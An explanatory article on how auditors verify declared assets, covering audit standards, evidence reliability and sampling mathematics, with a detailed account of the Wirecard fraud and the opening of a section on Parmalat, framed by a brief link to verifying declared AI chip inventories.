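# Wirecard, Enron and other failures of auditors to verify declared assets, and what they imply for declared AI chip inventories

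## How an audit establishes that an asset exists

In a financial audit, accountants from outside a company examine its accounts and publish an opinion on whether those accounts give a fair picture. The company's managers write the accounts, and the auditor starts from them. That arrangement has failed badly several times. Wirecard, a German payments company that collapsed in 2020, reported large bank balances on the word of a trustee, and Enron, an American energy company that went bankrupt in 2001, kept debts off its accounts. Arms inspectors similarly start from a state's own account of what it holds, as would anyone checking how many AI chips a country has in its data centers. All these checks start from a *declared inventory*, the list of assets that the inspected party says it holds.

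### What the auditor promises

Shareholders, lenders and suppliers rely on a company's accounts but cannot inspect its warehouses or call its banks themselves. Under *International Standard on Auditing 200*, the purpose of an audit is to give such people more confidence in the accounts. The standard is one of the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs) published by the International Federation of Accountants (IFAC), which most countries outside the United States use in some form. An audit presupposes a good deal of cooperation from the managers whose figures are being checked. They must have accepted responsibility for preparing the accounts, running the internal controls, and giving the auditor all relevant records and unrestricted access to staff.

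National law determines who picks the auditor. In Britain and Germany, the shareholders of a listed company vote on the appointment, normally on the board's nominee. In the United States, a committee of the board chooses the auditor and sets the fee. In either case, the company being audited pays the auditor.

The auditor does not promise that the accounts are correct. The opinion claims *reasonable assurance*, which IFAC defines as a high but not absolute level of assurance that the accounts as a whole contain no material misstatement, whether from fraud or from error. No percentage goes with the definition. Some auditors do plan their work with a simple product, which textbooks write as

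audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk.

Inherent risk is the chance that an item is wrong before anyone checks it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. An auditor who wants to hold overall risk at 5 percent, and estimates inherent risk at 100 percent and control risk at 50 percent, can accept a detection risk of 10 percent. These inputs are judgments, and the calculation is least reliable when managers themselves are cheating, because the people who run the controls are then trying to get round them. A low estimate of control risk means very little in that case.

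A misstatement or omission is *material* if one could reasonably expect it to influence the decisions that people make from the accounts. Auditors are not responsible for finding immaterial ones. A bank that lends to a car maker would care about a missing billion but not a missing forklift. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the Malaysian edition of the new international standard on fraud, even a small fraud is ordinarily material if a senior manager committed it, because it may put the integrity of management in doubt.

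### Existence and completeness

Managers who sign a set of accounts make several claims, which *AS 1105* sorts into five categories. *AS 1105* is the audit evidence standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Two of the categories matter most here. *Existence* is the claim that none of the listed assets are fictitious. *Completeness* is the claim that nothing that belongs on the list was left off, so it is false if someone hides assets or debts. A separate category, rights, covers the claim that the company holds or controls what it lists. If a company lists borrowed goods in its warehouse as its own, the goods exist but the claim of rights is false.

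Auditors test existence and completeness in opposite directions. To test whether the pallets on a company's stock list exist, an auditor picks lines from the list and looks for those pallets in the warehouse. For completeness, the auditor starts with pallets on the warehouse floor and checks whether they appear on the list.

The direction of a test determines which kind of false declaration it can catch. A fictitious pallet exists only on the list, so an auditor who starts from the pallets in the warehouse will never come across it. Working down the list will never lead the auditor to an unlisted pallet, which may even be in a warehouse the auditor has never heard of. This is why the PCAOB makes the relevance of evidence depend partly on whether the auditor designed the test to catch overstatement or understatement.

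Completeness is much harder to test than existence. An auditor testing existence works from a fixed list of items, usually with numbers and addresses, but there is no such list of the items a company has left out. To look for unlisted debts, an auditor has to find some other record in which they would appear, such as payments from the bank account after the end of the year, or a lender's own books. IFAC concedes that managers may withhold information, deliberately or otherwise, so the auditor cannot be certain that the information is complete even after testing for completeness.

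Whether existence or completeness matters more depends on what the inspected party stands to gain. A company seeking investors has reason to overstate its assets and understate its debts, so auditors mainly need to test whether the assets exist and whether the list of debts is complete. A state under a limit on AI chips would have reason to understate its assets, and its most likely lie would be to leave chips off its declaration. The warehouse test that auditors know best starts from the declared list and checks that each item is there, so it would miss those chips.

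### How hard each kind of evidence is to fake

The PCAOB has some general rules about reliability. A knowledgeable source outside the company is better than the company's own records, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence that comes indirectly, and an original is better than a copy. If one also asks what a cheat would have to do in each case, the rules suggest a rough order, from the easiest to fake to the hardest:

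1. **A document from the client.** Invoices, contracts and printouts of the ledger belong here. One employee with a computer can make them. American auditors must therefore test the accuracy and completeness of such records, or test the controls over them, and they may not rest a conclusion on conversations with staff alone.
2. **A third party's document that passes through an intermediary.** Examples are a bank statement that the client forwards by email, or a trustee's letter about an account at somebody else's bank. The bank may be perfectly honest and the document still false, since whoever carried it could have altered it or made it up. For fiscal years that begin on or after December 15, 2025, the PCAOB (2025) requires auditors to find out where electronic information of this kind came from and how the company handled it. They must then test whether the company changed it, or test the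 controls that should have prevented that.
3. **A direct reply from a third party.** Auditors call this an *external confirmation*: the bank writes to the auditor about the balance. To fake it, a cheat must intercept the exchange or recruit somebody at the bank.
4. **Physical observation.** The auditor sees, counts and tests the goods in person. The cheat now needs real objects or convincing dummies, and needs them in the right place on the right day.
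5. **Actual movement of the asset.** The auditor asks the client to pay a sum out of the doubtful account into one that the auditor already trusts, or to switch the machine on and run it. Money that does not exist will not arrive.

A direct reply is useful evidence only if the auditor has *control of the confirmation*, meaning that the auditor, not the client, chooses the address, sends the request and receives the answer. If the client supplies the address, the reply is no better than a document that came through an intermediary, though it will look identical to a direct reply in the file. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants treats every reply as open to some risk of interception, alteration or fraud. Its warning signs include an email address that the auditor does not recognize, a reply without the original chain of messages, and unusual disclaimers. In an example from the same guidance,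 a bank replies that an offshore subsidiary's account does not exist, and the auditor follows up and finds that the company has overstated its cash.

Physical observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and people may behave differently when watched. The PCAOB makes both points about observing stock counts. Auditors also cannot physically observe money in a bank. Having the client transfer the money avoids this problem, but it proves only that the transferred amount exists, and a resourceful client could borrow that amount briefly.

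The order is a rule of thumb with exceptions (an honest clerk's ledger is better evidence than a letter from a bribed banker). But under both the American and the international standards, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for its poor quality, so many forwarded bank statements may be worth less than one reply straight from the bank. Better evidence about listed items also does little to show that the list is complete, since an auditor who had watched every declared dollar being transferred would still know nothing about an undeclared account.

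### How many items to check

Auditors rarely check everything. AS 1105 allows them to test every item in an account, select specific items (such as those above a certain amount or those that look odd), or take a sample. If they select specific items, the standard does not allow them to project the results onto the rest of the account.

Random sampling supports a wider conclusion, and the mathematics is short. Suppose that a share *p* of the items on a list is false and that the auditor checks *n* items drawn at random. One draw misses the false items with probability 1 − *p*. All *n* draws miss them with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore

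P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

For 95 percent confidence, P is 0.95, and solving gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*). The auditor needs about 298 checks if 1 percent of the items are false, about 58 if 5 percent are false, and nearly 3,000 if one item in a thousand is false. When *p* is small, *n* is approximately 3 / *p*.

The number of checks needed barely depends on the length of the list. If 1% of the items are false, an auditor who never checks the same item twice needs about 294 checks for a list of 10,000 items and about 298 for a list of ten million. This makes sampling very useful for large inventories. The formula gives the chance of finding a false item, not an estimate of how many there are. But finding one may be enough to change the audit, because under the amendments that accompany the revised fraud standard, auditors are to assume that a fraud is unlikely to be an isolated occurrence.

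All of this rests on two conditions, and the well-known frauds broke one or the other.

**Checking a false item exposes it only if the auditor recognizes that it is false.** Let *d* be the probability that the auditor does so. The chance of detecting at least one false item becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^*n*. With 1 percent of items false and 298 checks, a *d* of one half cuts this chance from 95 percent to about 78 percent, and a *d* of one tenth cuts it to about 26 percent. If the forgery is so good that *d* is zero, the chance is zero for any number of checks. The formula also assumes that the checks are independent, so it can overstate the chance of detection. If a single corrupt trustee or clerk vouches for every item, the checks succeed or fail together, and those after the first add almost nothing.

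Detecting a large fraud often depends only on whether the evidence for the false assets looks false. If those assets sit in a few enormous balances, as at Wirecard, any competent auditor will select those balances for testing, regardless of how the rest of the sample is drawn.

**Sampling can reveal a false or hidden item only if the item is on the list being sampled.** Suppose that a company has 1,000 loans to repay and lists 950. An auditor who checks all 950 with perfect evidence will find nothing wrong, because every listed loan is recorded correctly. The share *p* is zero among the listed loans, so no sample size *n* would reveal the missing 50. Enron's accounts failed in roughly this way. They were misleading because of what they left out, so nobody needed to forge a bank's reply. To find such omissions, an auditor needs a second list that the inspected party did not write.

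Random selection must also be unpredictable to the client. Staff who know which sites the auditor visits each year can keep those sites in order. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants therefore requires some unpredictability in what auditors test, when they test it and how much they test. Its examples include unannounced site visits and tests of balances that were previously overlooked because they were small.

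### What auditors owe on fraud

Auditors often say that an audit is not a fraud investigation, and the standards partly support them. According to IFAC, an audit is not an official inquiry into wrongdoing, and the auditor has no legal power of search. Neither IFAC nor the PCAOB expects auditors to be experts in authenticating documents. Readers want the opinion within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price, and an auditor who presumed every record fraudulent until proven genuine would never finish. Under the version of ISA 200 that took effect in December 2009, auditors may accept records as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise.

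The standards also place the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud on the company's managers and the board that oversees them. This is sensible when a storekeeper is stealing stock, but much less useful when the managers themselves commit the fraud. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants accepts that auditors are more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees, because managers can alter records and override the controls that would stop anyone else. Collusion can also make false evidence look persuasive.

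But "not a fraud investigation" does not mean "not responsible for fraud". The promise of reasonable assurance covers misstatement from fraud just as it covers error, and the limits of an audit do not entitle the auditor to settle for evidence that is less than persuasive. Under revised ISA 240 the auditor must, among other things:

- discuss within the team how and where managers could falsify the accounts and conceal it;
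- assume in every audit that managers may override controls, and so test journal entries whatever the assessed risk;
- start from a presumption that there is a risk of fraud in revenue;
- design tests in a way that does not favor evidence supporting management's claims;
- investigate when answers from different people conflict or when a document may not be authentic;
- treat an allegation of fraud from anyone, inside or outside the company, as suspected fraud, and look into it.

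If the auditor still cannot get enough evidence to decide whether fraud has materially distorted the accounts, they must work out how this affects the published opinion and, in exceptional cases, consider resigning.

Several of these duties are older than the revision. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the international standards, began the revision after corporate scandals led people to ask what auditors were for, and all 16 of its members voted for the new text, according to the IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025). The old standard described the auditor's responsibilities and the inherent limits of an audit in a single paragraph. The new one states the responsibilities first and separately, so that the limits no longer seem to reduce them. The IAASB (2025) also points to stronger requirements on skepticism, a new section on what to do once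 fraud is suspected, and more openness about fraud in the published audit reports of listed companies.

The revised standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after December 15, 2026, so companies with a January-to-December year will get their first opinions under it in early 2028. Britain's Financial Reporting Council has published its own revision, *ISA (UK) 240*, with the same starting date. In the United States, the board that writes standards for audits of unlisted companies proposed an update days before the international one appeared, according to Cohn's *IAASB revises auditor fraud standard*.

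The revision changes auditors' duties on forged documents less than one might expect. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants lists suspicious signs, such as unexpected logos or addresses, serial numbers out of sequence, and electronic files with an editing date later than their stated final date. An auditor who notices one must investigate, perhaps by contacting the third party directly or bringing in an expert. But the guidance expressly does not require auditors to run tests designed to find these signs, so a careful forgery may never trigger an investigation.

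The same text partly answers this. It names the existence of cash as a claim that falsified confirmations or bank statements can undermine, and it requires auditors who have identified a fraud risk to seek more persuasive evidence, for instance from third parties or several independent sources. An auditor who treats a large cash balance as a fraud risk must therefore seek stronger evidence even if no document looks odd. But the auditor still has to judge whether the balance is a fraud risk before there is anything suspicious to see.

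## Wirecard: bank balances vouched for by a trustee

Wirecard, based near Munich, handled card payments for shops and websites. It joined the DAX, the index of Germany's largest listed companies, in September 2018. Its market value was then €24.6 billion, according to *A 'rogue employee,' forged signatures* (Batino, Barnert and Syed, 2020). On 18 June 2020 Wirecard announced that its auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), could not obtain sufficient evidence for €1.9 billion of its cash. This was about a quarter of its balance sheet, according to BTW Media's review of the official records. Wirecard filed for insolvency a week later. EY had given the company clean audit opinions for almost ten years, according to The Irish Times' *EY audit failings on Wirecard laid bare in 'dynamite' report*.

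Wirecard had claimed that the money was in escrow accounts in Asia. In an escrow account, a trustee holds money for others and releases it only when agreed conditions are met. For years, the main evidence that the money existed was letters from the trustee.

### How the partner business worked on paper

Wirecard lacked licences to process payments in some Asian countries. It said it referred merchants there to local partners, which handled the payments on its behalf. Handling a merchant's card payments is known as acquiring, so Wirecard called this business *third-party acquiring*. Most of it supposedly ran through three partners: Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and Payeasy in the Philippines. The names appear in finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026), a trial report by the German news agency dpa.

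The clearest description of the bookkeeping comes from KPMG, a rival of EY's that Wirecard's supervisory board hired in October 2019 to look into press allegations. According to KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), the partner business entered Wirecard's accounts in four steps:

1. A merchant paid a fee on its card transactions. A Wirecard subsidiary in Dubai, Dublin or the Munich suburb of Aschheim booked the whole fee as revenue.
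2. The partner earned a commission for processing the payments, and the subsidiary booked that as a cost.
3. The partner now owed Wirecard the difference.
4. The partner settled most of this debt by paying into an escrow account, and Wirecard booked the balance there as cash.

If the merchants paid €100 in fees and the partner's commission was €40, Wirecard would report €60 of profit before its other costs and, once the partner had paid, €60 more in cash.

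Wirecard also had an explanation for why a trustee held the cash. It had promised to cover the partners' losses, for example when cardholders got their money back or a card network imposed a penalty, and the escrow deposits were the collateral for that promise. This arrangement would suit anybody inventing the profits. Fictitious profits need a matching asset in the accounts. If that asset is an unpaid debt, it grows every year until an auditor asks about it, whereas cash looks like money the company has already collected. And because this cash was collateral, nobody would expect Wirecard to spend it or keep it in its own bank.

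On paper, the partner business earned most of Wirecard's profit. The *Financial Times* (FT), working from an internal Wirecard spreadsheet, reported that in 2016 the three partners brought in €541 million of revenue and €290 million of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, which was 95 percent of the group's total earnings on that measure. One partner processed €4.2 billion of the €62 billion in payments that Wirecard handled that year, or about 7 percent, but supposedly produced more profit than all the rest. KPMG could not test the spreadsheet, but Wirecard's own books also attributed most of the group's operating profit to the subsidiaries that worked with the partners.

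### What EY accepted, and from whom

The disputed audits are mainly those for 2016 to 2018. KPMG asked for evidence that the partner revenue in those years was real, and received the kinds of documents listed below. Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) cites several of them to support the claim that the revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit.

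| Document | Who produced it | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Letters confirming the escrow balances | The Singapore trustee | Whether a bank held the money |
| Letters confirming the debts owed to Wirecard | The partners | Whether merchants had paid any fees |
| Quarterly statements of transactions and commissions | The partners, by email | Whether the transactions took place |
| Screenshots of transaction volumes | Taken from the partners' systems, among others | Whether real payments lay behind the totals |
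| Minutes of quarterly meetings | Wirecard and the partners | The same |
| Contracts and price lists | Wirecard and the partners | Whether anybody had acted on them |
| Bank statements for €85 million of receipts | Wirecard Bank, a subsidiary | Where the partners had got the money |

None of these came from an outside bank. The partners and the trustee were formally third parties, but the partners' own business was in doubt, and the trustee was describing an account at a bank it did not run. Of these, only the Wirecard Bank statements showed money arriving in an account, and they covered €85 million. The partners had supposedly paid about €1 billion more into the escrow accounts between 2016 and 2018, and for that KPMG received only the trustee's letters.

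In its letters each quarter, the trustee gave one balance for each Wirecard subsidiary, without listing any payments in or out. Wirecard's bookkeepers then made a single entry that raised the account to the new balance. KPMG compared Wirecard's books with the confirmations the trustee had sent the auditor and found no discrepancies, which is unsurprising because the bookkeepers had taken their figures from the trustee.

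Within days of the collapse, the FT reported, citing people with direct knowledge, that from 2016 to 2018 EY had relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and the trustee to verify money supposedly held at OCBC, a large bank in Singapore. Kahn (2020), in *If Ernst & Young auditors had done this one thing*, retells the FT's account and adds that OCBC later denied that Wirecard or its trustee had ever held an escrow account there. A senior auditor at another firm called checking a bank balance "day-one training at audit school".

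So if EY had looked up OCBC's address independently and written to the bank, OCBC could not honestly have confirmed the balance. The bank might have refused to discuss a trustee's account without the trustee's consent. But EY could have asked the trustee for consent, and if the trustee had refused, EY would have had good reason to distrust the letters. If the FT's account is right, EY never asked the bank in those three years, so nobody needed to bribe an OCBC employee or forge the bank's stationery.

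In EY's defence, KPMG acknowledges that forensic investigations like its own sometimes apply higher standards than an annual audit, and Wirecard's structure meant that much of the evidence belonged to other companies. But confirming bank balances is a routine audit step, and KPMG called bank statements or confirmations for the escrow accounts "absolutely necessary" as proof that the funds existed. EY was also responsible for the relevant subsidiaries. KPMG found that EY had included the Dubai and Dublin companies in full in its group audits, contrary to the FT's allegation that the group auditor did not audit their accounts.

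### A confirmation dated nine months too early

Some of the trustee's paperwork was obviously poor. In October 2026 Markus Födisch, the presiding judge in the criminal trial in Munich, questioned Wirecard's former chief accountant about a set of confirmed balances from March 2018 (finanzen.at, *Wirecard-Prozess*, 2026, from a dpa dispatch). The accountant, whom German media call E., is one of three defendants and denies the charges.

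The Singapore trustee wrote that the accounts had held about €660 million in December 2017, but dated the confirmation March 2017, nine months earlier. A day later E. received a corrected version with the right date, but each balance had also changed by millions of euros. E. told the court that he had not dealt with the details and had no explanation.

Correcting a clerical mistake like a wrong date should leave the balances unchanged, because they are supposed to come from the bank's records, and the bank's records for December had not changed overnight. Anyone who compared the two versions would have had to ask where the trustee got the figures. The trustee had also addressed the letter to the chief accountant. Because EY had given up control of the confirmation, Wirecard could see it, object to it and get another before an auditor needed to know about it. If EY saw only the second version,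 it would not have seen the wrong date.

Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sent the German parliamentary inquiry a report on the partner business. A document from the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, describes one annex as a balance confirmation for 2016 in the name of Citadelle, the Singapore trustee, with recognizably manipulated signatures. The inquiry asked its investigators whether EY's audit files contained the confirmation, and in what electronic form.

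### The first articles and the short-selling ban

Outsiders began to expose the fraud by using sources that Wirecard did not control. From 30 January 2019, the FT published allegations that Wirecard's subsidiaries in Singapore had overstated revenue, backdated contracts and made circular entries in their books. Whistleblowers gave the newspaper information on several parts of the group. One said that the revenue recorded for the Dubai subsidiary never passed through its bank accounts, a claim that a request to the bank would have tested.

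Wirecard commissioned law firms to investigate. According to another paper from the Bundestag records, the company published a statement in March 2019 on the findings of one of them, Rajah & Tann.

BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, first acted against short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back after the price falls. On 18 February 2019 it banned new or larger net short positions in Wirecard for two months. BTW Media points out that the legal basis was a threat to market confidence and stability, so BaFin was not certifying that the accounts were sound. But the ban still set the regulator against the people who doubted the company.

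The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's financial regulators, reviewed the episode in 2020. According to BTW Media's summary, it found that BaFin's market-abuse teams did not reliably pass on media reports and complaints to the staff who checked company accounts. BaFin was also only the second stage of accounting enforcement. A private body, the Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel, examined accounts first and depended on the company's cooperation. The panel began examining Wirecard's 2018 half-year report in February 2019 but added the partner business only in October.

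Between April and December of that year, the FT reported on the partners. For one article, reporters tried to contact 34 names that internal records listed as customers of one partner. Eight had closed down by the time Wirecard's records showed business with them in 2017, and another fifteen said they had never heard of the partner. Wirecard replied that each name was only a label for a group of hundreds of real merchants.

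The FT had in effect run its own external confirmation, choosing whom to contact and how. The result did not prove that the revenue was fictitious, since Wirecard's explanation was possible. KPMG later researched the eight closed companies and found that seven might have been gone or inactive in 2017. It asked Wirecard which real customers were behind the labels for 2016 to 2018 but received no list. Wirecard supplied a list of 33 companies for 2019, and KPMG found 32 of them in company registers. This confirmed that the 32 companies existed, but not that they had paid Wirecard any fees.

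### KPMG's special audit

KPMG started work on 31 October 2019. The enforcement panel suspended its own examination to wait for the result, which ESMA considered understandable at first. The official inquiry therefore depended on an investigation that Wirecard had commissioned and whose access it largely controlled.

That access was poor. Wirecard delivered some documents months late, postponed interviews with key staff, and sent almost everything as electronic copies that KPMG could not authenticate. The company told KPMG that no formal minutes existed of the quarterly partner meetings in 2016 and 2017, but on 23 April 2020, four days before KPMG finished its report, EY produced minutes for those years. KPMG included a general warning in its report that it had not checked the authenticity of documents delivered so late.

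KPMG learned that the Singapore trustee had ended its relationship with Wirecard in the last quarter of 2019, after KPMG's appointment or shortly before it, and no longer answered Wirecard's requests. So KPMG could not get statements for the accounts that were supposed to have held the money from 2016 to 2018. On the old trustee's recommendation, Wirecard appointed an Asian law firm as the new trustee. KPMG received no evidence that anyone had assessed the reliability of either trustee. The board resolution approving the new trustee was dated 20 February 2020, about three months after it had taken over.

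Wirecard said that the money had moved too, from Singapore to two banks in the Philippines. Over the next weeks KPMG received several pieces of evidence about these accounts, each slightly better than the one before:

- **February and early March 2020.** KPMG received electronic copies of statements for four accounts, two at each bank. Each account showed a first payment of €1,000 in early December 2019 and a second payment on 16 December. The accounts were in the new trustee's name, and nothing on the statements referred to Wirecard.
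- **4 March.** KPMG visited the banks. An employee at a branch of one of them said that the bank was holding the balances for Wirecard. On the same date Wirecard's management board signed a letter to KPMG about the escrow accounts.
- **16 and 17 March.** The two banks apparently wrote to EY, naming Wirecard companies as the beneficial owners of the money. EY passed scans of these letters to KPMG.

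KPMG compared one bank's letters with its statements and found that each confirmed balance was €1,000 lower than the statement showed. The explanation given was that the new trustee had paid in €1,000 of its own money to open each account, and the letters counted only Wirecard's share. A discrepancy with a plausible explanation can make documents more convincing than a perfect match would, since people expect forgers to copy figures exactly.

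KPMG still did not accept the letters as reliable. It wanted direct replies from the departments at each bank that normally answer such inquiries, but was told that the pandemic had delayed them. Brian Fox, who founded a company that handles bank confirmations electronically, told Kahn that in many frauds of this type a cheat recruits someone at the bank, but rarely the person authorized to confirm balances. He said auditors very rarely check the authority of whoever replies, though the standards require it.

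With a test transfer out of the Philippine accounts, KPMG would not have had to choose between a branch employee's word and a scanned document.

KPMG could not say whether the revenue for 2016 to 2018 existed, and it called this an obstacle to the investigation. Wirecard told the stock market in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of balance-sheet forgery. The NZ Herald reported that Markus Braun, the chief executive, told journalists that nobody had reason for "even the faintest doubts" about the account balances. KPMG had indeed found no proof of forgery, but it had spent six months trying to verify about €1 billion of payments and had failed, which is a terrible result for a company asked to produce a bank statement.

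Wirecard had moved the partner business onto its own data platform in 2019, so it could give KPMG more than 200 million transaction records for December of that year. KPMG compared them with the partners' statements for the month and found that transaction volumes and counts differed by at most 0.017 percent. It reported that its interim analysis gave it no significant doubts about the authenticity of the data. The trial court has since said that it sees no sign that the partner business existed. If the court is right, the records described payments that never took place or that had nothing to do with this business. The comparison showed only that two sets of records agreed, and neither set came from a bank or a merchant. KPMG had planned to contact merchants directly and to trace payments into the trust accounts, but it had not yet done so.

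### The banks' denials

EY was then auditing the 2019 accounts and refused to sign them. Wirecard announced on 18 June 2020 that there were indications someone had given EY spurious balance confirmations. It also warned that lenders could call in about €2 billion of loans if it failed to publish audited accounts by the next day.

The two Philippine banks, BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands, then denied that Wirecard was a customer. Nestor Tan, BDO's chief executive, told Batino and colleagues that a "rogue employee" had falsified documents and forged bank officers' signatures. The Philippine central bank said the money had never entered the country's financial system, according to DW's *Wirecard committed 'elaborate fraud' say auditors* (2020).

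A person familiar with the matter told Batino and colleagues that Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, spent two days trying to reach the banks and the trustees. Wirecard suspended him, and he has been a fugitive since. On 22 June Wirecard's board conceded that the €1.9 billion probably did not exist. Three days later the company filed for insolvency.

The scheme was easy to maintain as long as auditors accepted a trustee's word about a bank in Singapore. Once people started visiting banks, it required false bank statements and at least one cooperative bank employee, and it lasted only a few more months. It ended when the banks themselves, rather than a branch employee, said whether Wirecard had any money there.

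### EY's defence and the official findings

EY said that it was also a victim. In June 2020 it pointed to "an elaborate and sophisticated fraud involving multiple parties around the world" and argued that even the most robust audit procedures might not uncover such a fraud.

This defence is reasonable for the spring of 2020, when there were false documents from several sources, at least one apparently with help from inside a bank, and EY did eventually withhold its opinion. It is much weaker for 2016 to 2018, because the reported evidence for those years came from the partners, the trustee and Wirecard, with no banker involved. Several parties had to collude to produce that evidence, but an honest answer from OCBC would have contradicted them all.

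The parliamentary inquiry took a similar view. It appointed Martin Wambach of the accounting firm Rödl & Partner as special investigator, and his team reviewed 90 gigabytes of EY's data, including working papers and 40,000 emails, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *Damning report into EY audit of Wirecard fraud released*. His team's report, Rödl & Partner (2021), known as the Wambach report, has separate sections on the quality of the balance confirmations and on Project Ring, an earlier special investigation at Wirecard by EY's own forensic specialists.

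Parliament initially kept the report secret, but a person familiar with it described the findings to reporters. The report identified about eleven instances in which EY failed to take steps that could have uncovered the fraud, according to Bloomberg's *EY's Wirecard Audits Faulted by German Parliament Investigator*. The report also described EY's evidence as unreliable because it came from Wirecard's own statements rather than from neutral parties such as banks.

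The inquiry drew on Wambach's work to conclude that EY had seriously neglected essential audit procedures. In a passage quoted by European Investors, it noted that an EY paper had described the partner business accurately and proposed booking the partners' transactions gross, meaning that Wirecard counted the whole merchant fee as its revenue. The inquiry reasoned that if EY understood the business well enough to advise on its bookkeeping, it could and should have checked whether the business was really taking place.

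In 2023 the German audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the 2016 to 2018 audits of Wirecard and of Wirecard Bank. BTW Media reports that the final measures against the firm included a €500,000 fine and a two-year ban on accepting new statutory audits of public-interest entities, which include listed companies and banks. The original decision also covered five individual auditors, while others avoided a decision by giving up their licences.

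The fine is tiny next to €1.9 billion, but the two-year ban on taking new listed clients is probably the heavier penalty for a large audit firm. APAS's findings are the firmest against EY so far because APAS has jurisdiction over audit quality, though they don't bind the civil or criminal courts.

### The reform law

Germany responded with the Act to Strengthen Financial Market Integrity (FISG). It abolished the two-tier system, so from 2022 BaFin examined company accounts directly instead of waiting for a private panel. The reforms also gave BaFin stronger forensic powers, made it easier for authorities to share information, and tightened the rules on conflicts of interest and auditor independence.

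These powers would have been most useful in the winter of 2019, when the panel was waiting for KPMG, which was itself waiting for Wirecard. KPMG asked Wirecard to release it from confidentiality so that it could speak to the panel, but Wirecard did not. A regulator with its own investigators would not have needed the company's permission. But it would have had no direct authority over a trustee in Singapore and would have depended on foreign regulators for help.

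ESMA reviewed the German framework again in 2024 and found it substantially better. BTW Media reasonably cautions that the real test will be how BaFin handles an actual case.

### Claims against EY

Investors seeking compensation have focused on EY because it is solvent. Wirecard is bankrupt, and few people expect to recover much from its former managers. About 50,000 shareholders lost a total of €24 billion, according to Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard*.

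German courts can decide questions common to many investor lawsuits in a single model case. In February 2025 the Bavarian Supreme Court ruled that claims against EY could not be part of the Wirecard model case. The court reasoned that the model case procedure covers false information to the capital market, and that Wirecard's management had published the accounts, including EY's opinions. The model claimant and 1,076 other investors appealed. The Federal Court of Justice rejected all the appeals in October 2026, as finanzen.net's *Wirecard-Skandal* (2026) reports.

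Investors can still sue EY individually, but the Federal Court indicated that EY would be liable to them only for intentional harm contrary to good morals, so careless auditing would not be enough. This is according to Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026), a statement from the model claimant's lawyers. The lawyers, who have an interest in sounding confident, say that the evidence meets this standard and that they welcome the ruling because suspended lawsuits can now resume. Investors who had only registered a claim in the model case have three months to file their own lawsuits. Radomsky, in *Dämpfer für Wirecard-Aktionäre*, sees the ruling, and another from a different court within days of it, as a clear setback for thousands of former shareholders.

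Jaffé, the insolvency administrator, has had more success getting access to evidence. In December 2025 the Federal Court held that EY must largely let him inspect its working papers for the audits of 2016 to 2019 and for Project Ring. His request for the 2014 and 2015 papers came too late. In a separate case, a Munich court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because they materially overstated its assets, a finding that did not require the court to decide who had forged what.

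### The criminal trial

The trial of Braun, E. and Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's business in Dubai, began on 8 December 2022. Prosecutors accuse them of inventing revenue for years to deceive the banks that lent to Wirecard, which was actually losing money. They put the damage at €3 billion. Kurier reports that the court has used a lower figure of at least €747 million as the loss relevant to sentencing. The maximum sentence is 15 years.

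Bellenhaus has confirmed the prosecution's account in all essential points and called the figures in Wirecard's accounts "synthetic fictions". Braun denies the charges and says he knew of no fraud. He maintains that the partner business was genuine and that Marsalek, Bellenhaus and others secretly diverted the profits. As evidence of good faith, he points out that most of his fortune was in Wirecard shares.

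The two accounts differ on whether the money ever existed. Födisch has said that the court found no indication of a real partner business or of the embezzlement that Braun describes, according to a September dispatch in finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Prozess* (2026). Jaffé has found no trace of the money. But by mid-November no document had emerged that proved Braun's involvement beyond doubt. The chat histories from his phone are missing, and dozens of foreign witnesses could not be found, refused to testify or ignored the court's requests. The judges have repeatedly signalled that they do not believe Braun, but they have not convicted him.

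Reports give two figures for the missing money. Wirecard announced in June 2020 that EY could not verify €1.9 billion in the trust accounts. In late 2026, dpa instead reported that nobody could find €1.7 billion of booked balances. It didn't explain how it arrived at the lower figure or which accounts that figure leaves out, so the two can't be reconciled from the coverage. The difference does not affect the dispute over whether the partner business was real.

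In February 2025, the court narrowed the case to the ten most important charges to shorten the trial, but new questions kept coming up, according to finanzen.at's *Terminprobleme* (2026). On 3 December 2026, the 298th day of hearings, the judges set out a schedule for the end of the trial. The verdict is planned for 14 January 2027 but could still be delayed, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*. Before then, Braun intends to use his right to a last word to speak for an entire day.

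## Parmalat, Satyam and Peregrine: forged bank confirmations and the rules written since

Auditors had accepted false evidence of bank balances before Wirecard. Parmalat in Italy, Satyam in India and Peregrine Financial in the United States all reported large balances that their banks did not hold. In each case the bank was well known and its records were accurate, so an honest reply sent directly to the auditor could have ended the fraud at any time. The frauds lasted because someone at the company could interfere with communication between the auditor and the bank.

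### Parmalat: one account and one letter

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, told investors in 2003 that it had more cash than it needed. Much of this money supposedly belonged to Bonlat Financing Corporation, a subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. Bonlat claimed to hold €3.95 billion in cash and marketable securities at Bank of America in New York at the end of 2002. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that neither the account nor the assets existed. Bonlat's auditors had certified its 2002 accounts based on a forged bank confirmation.

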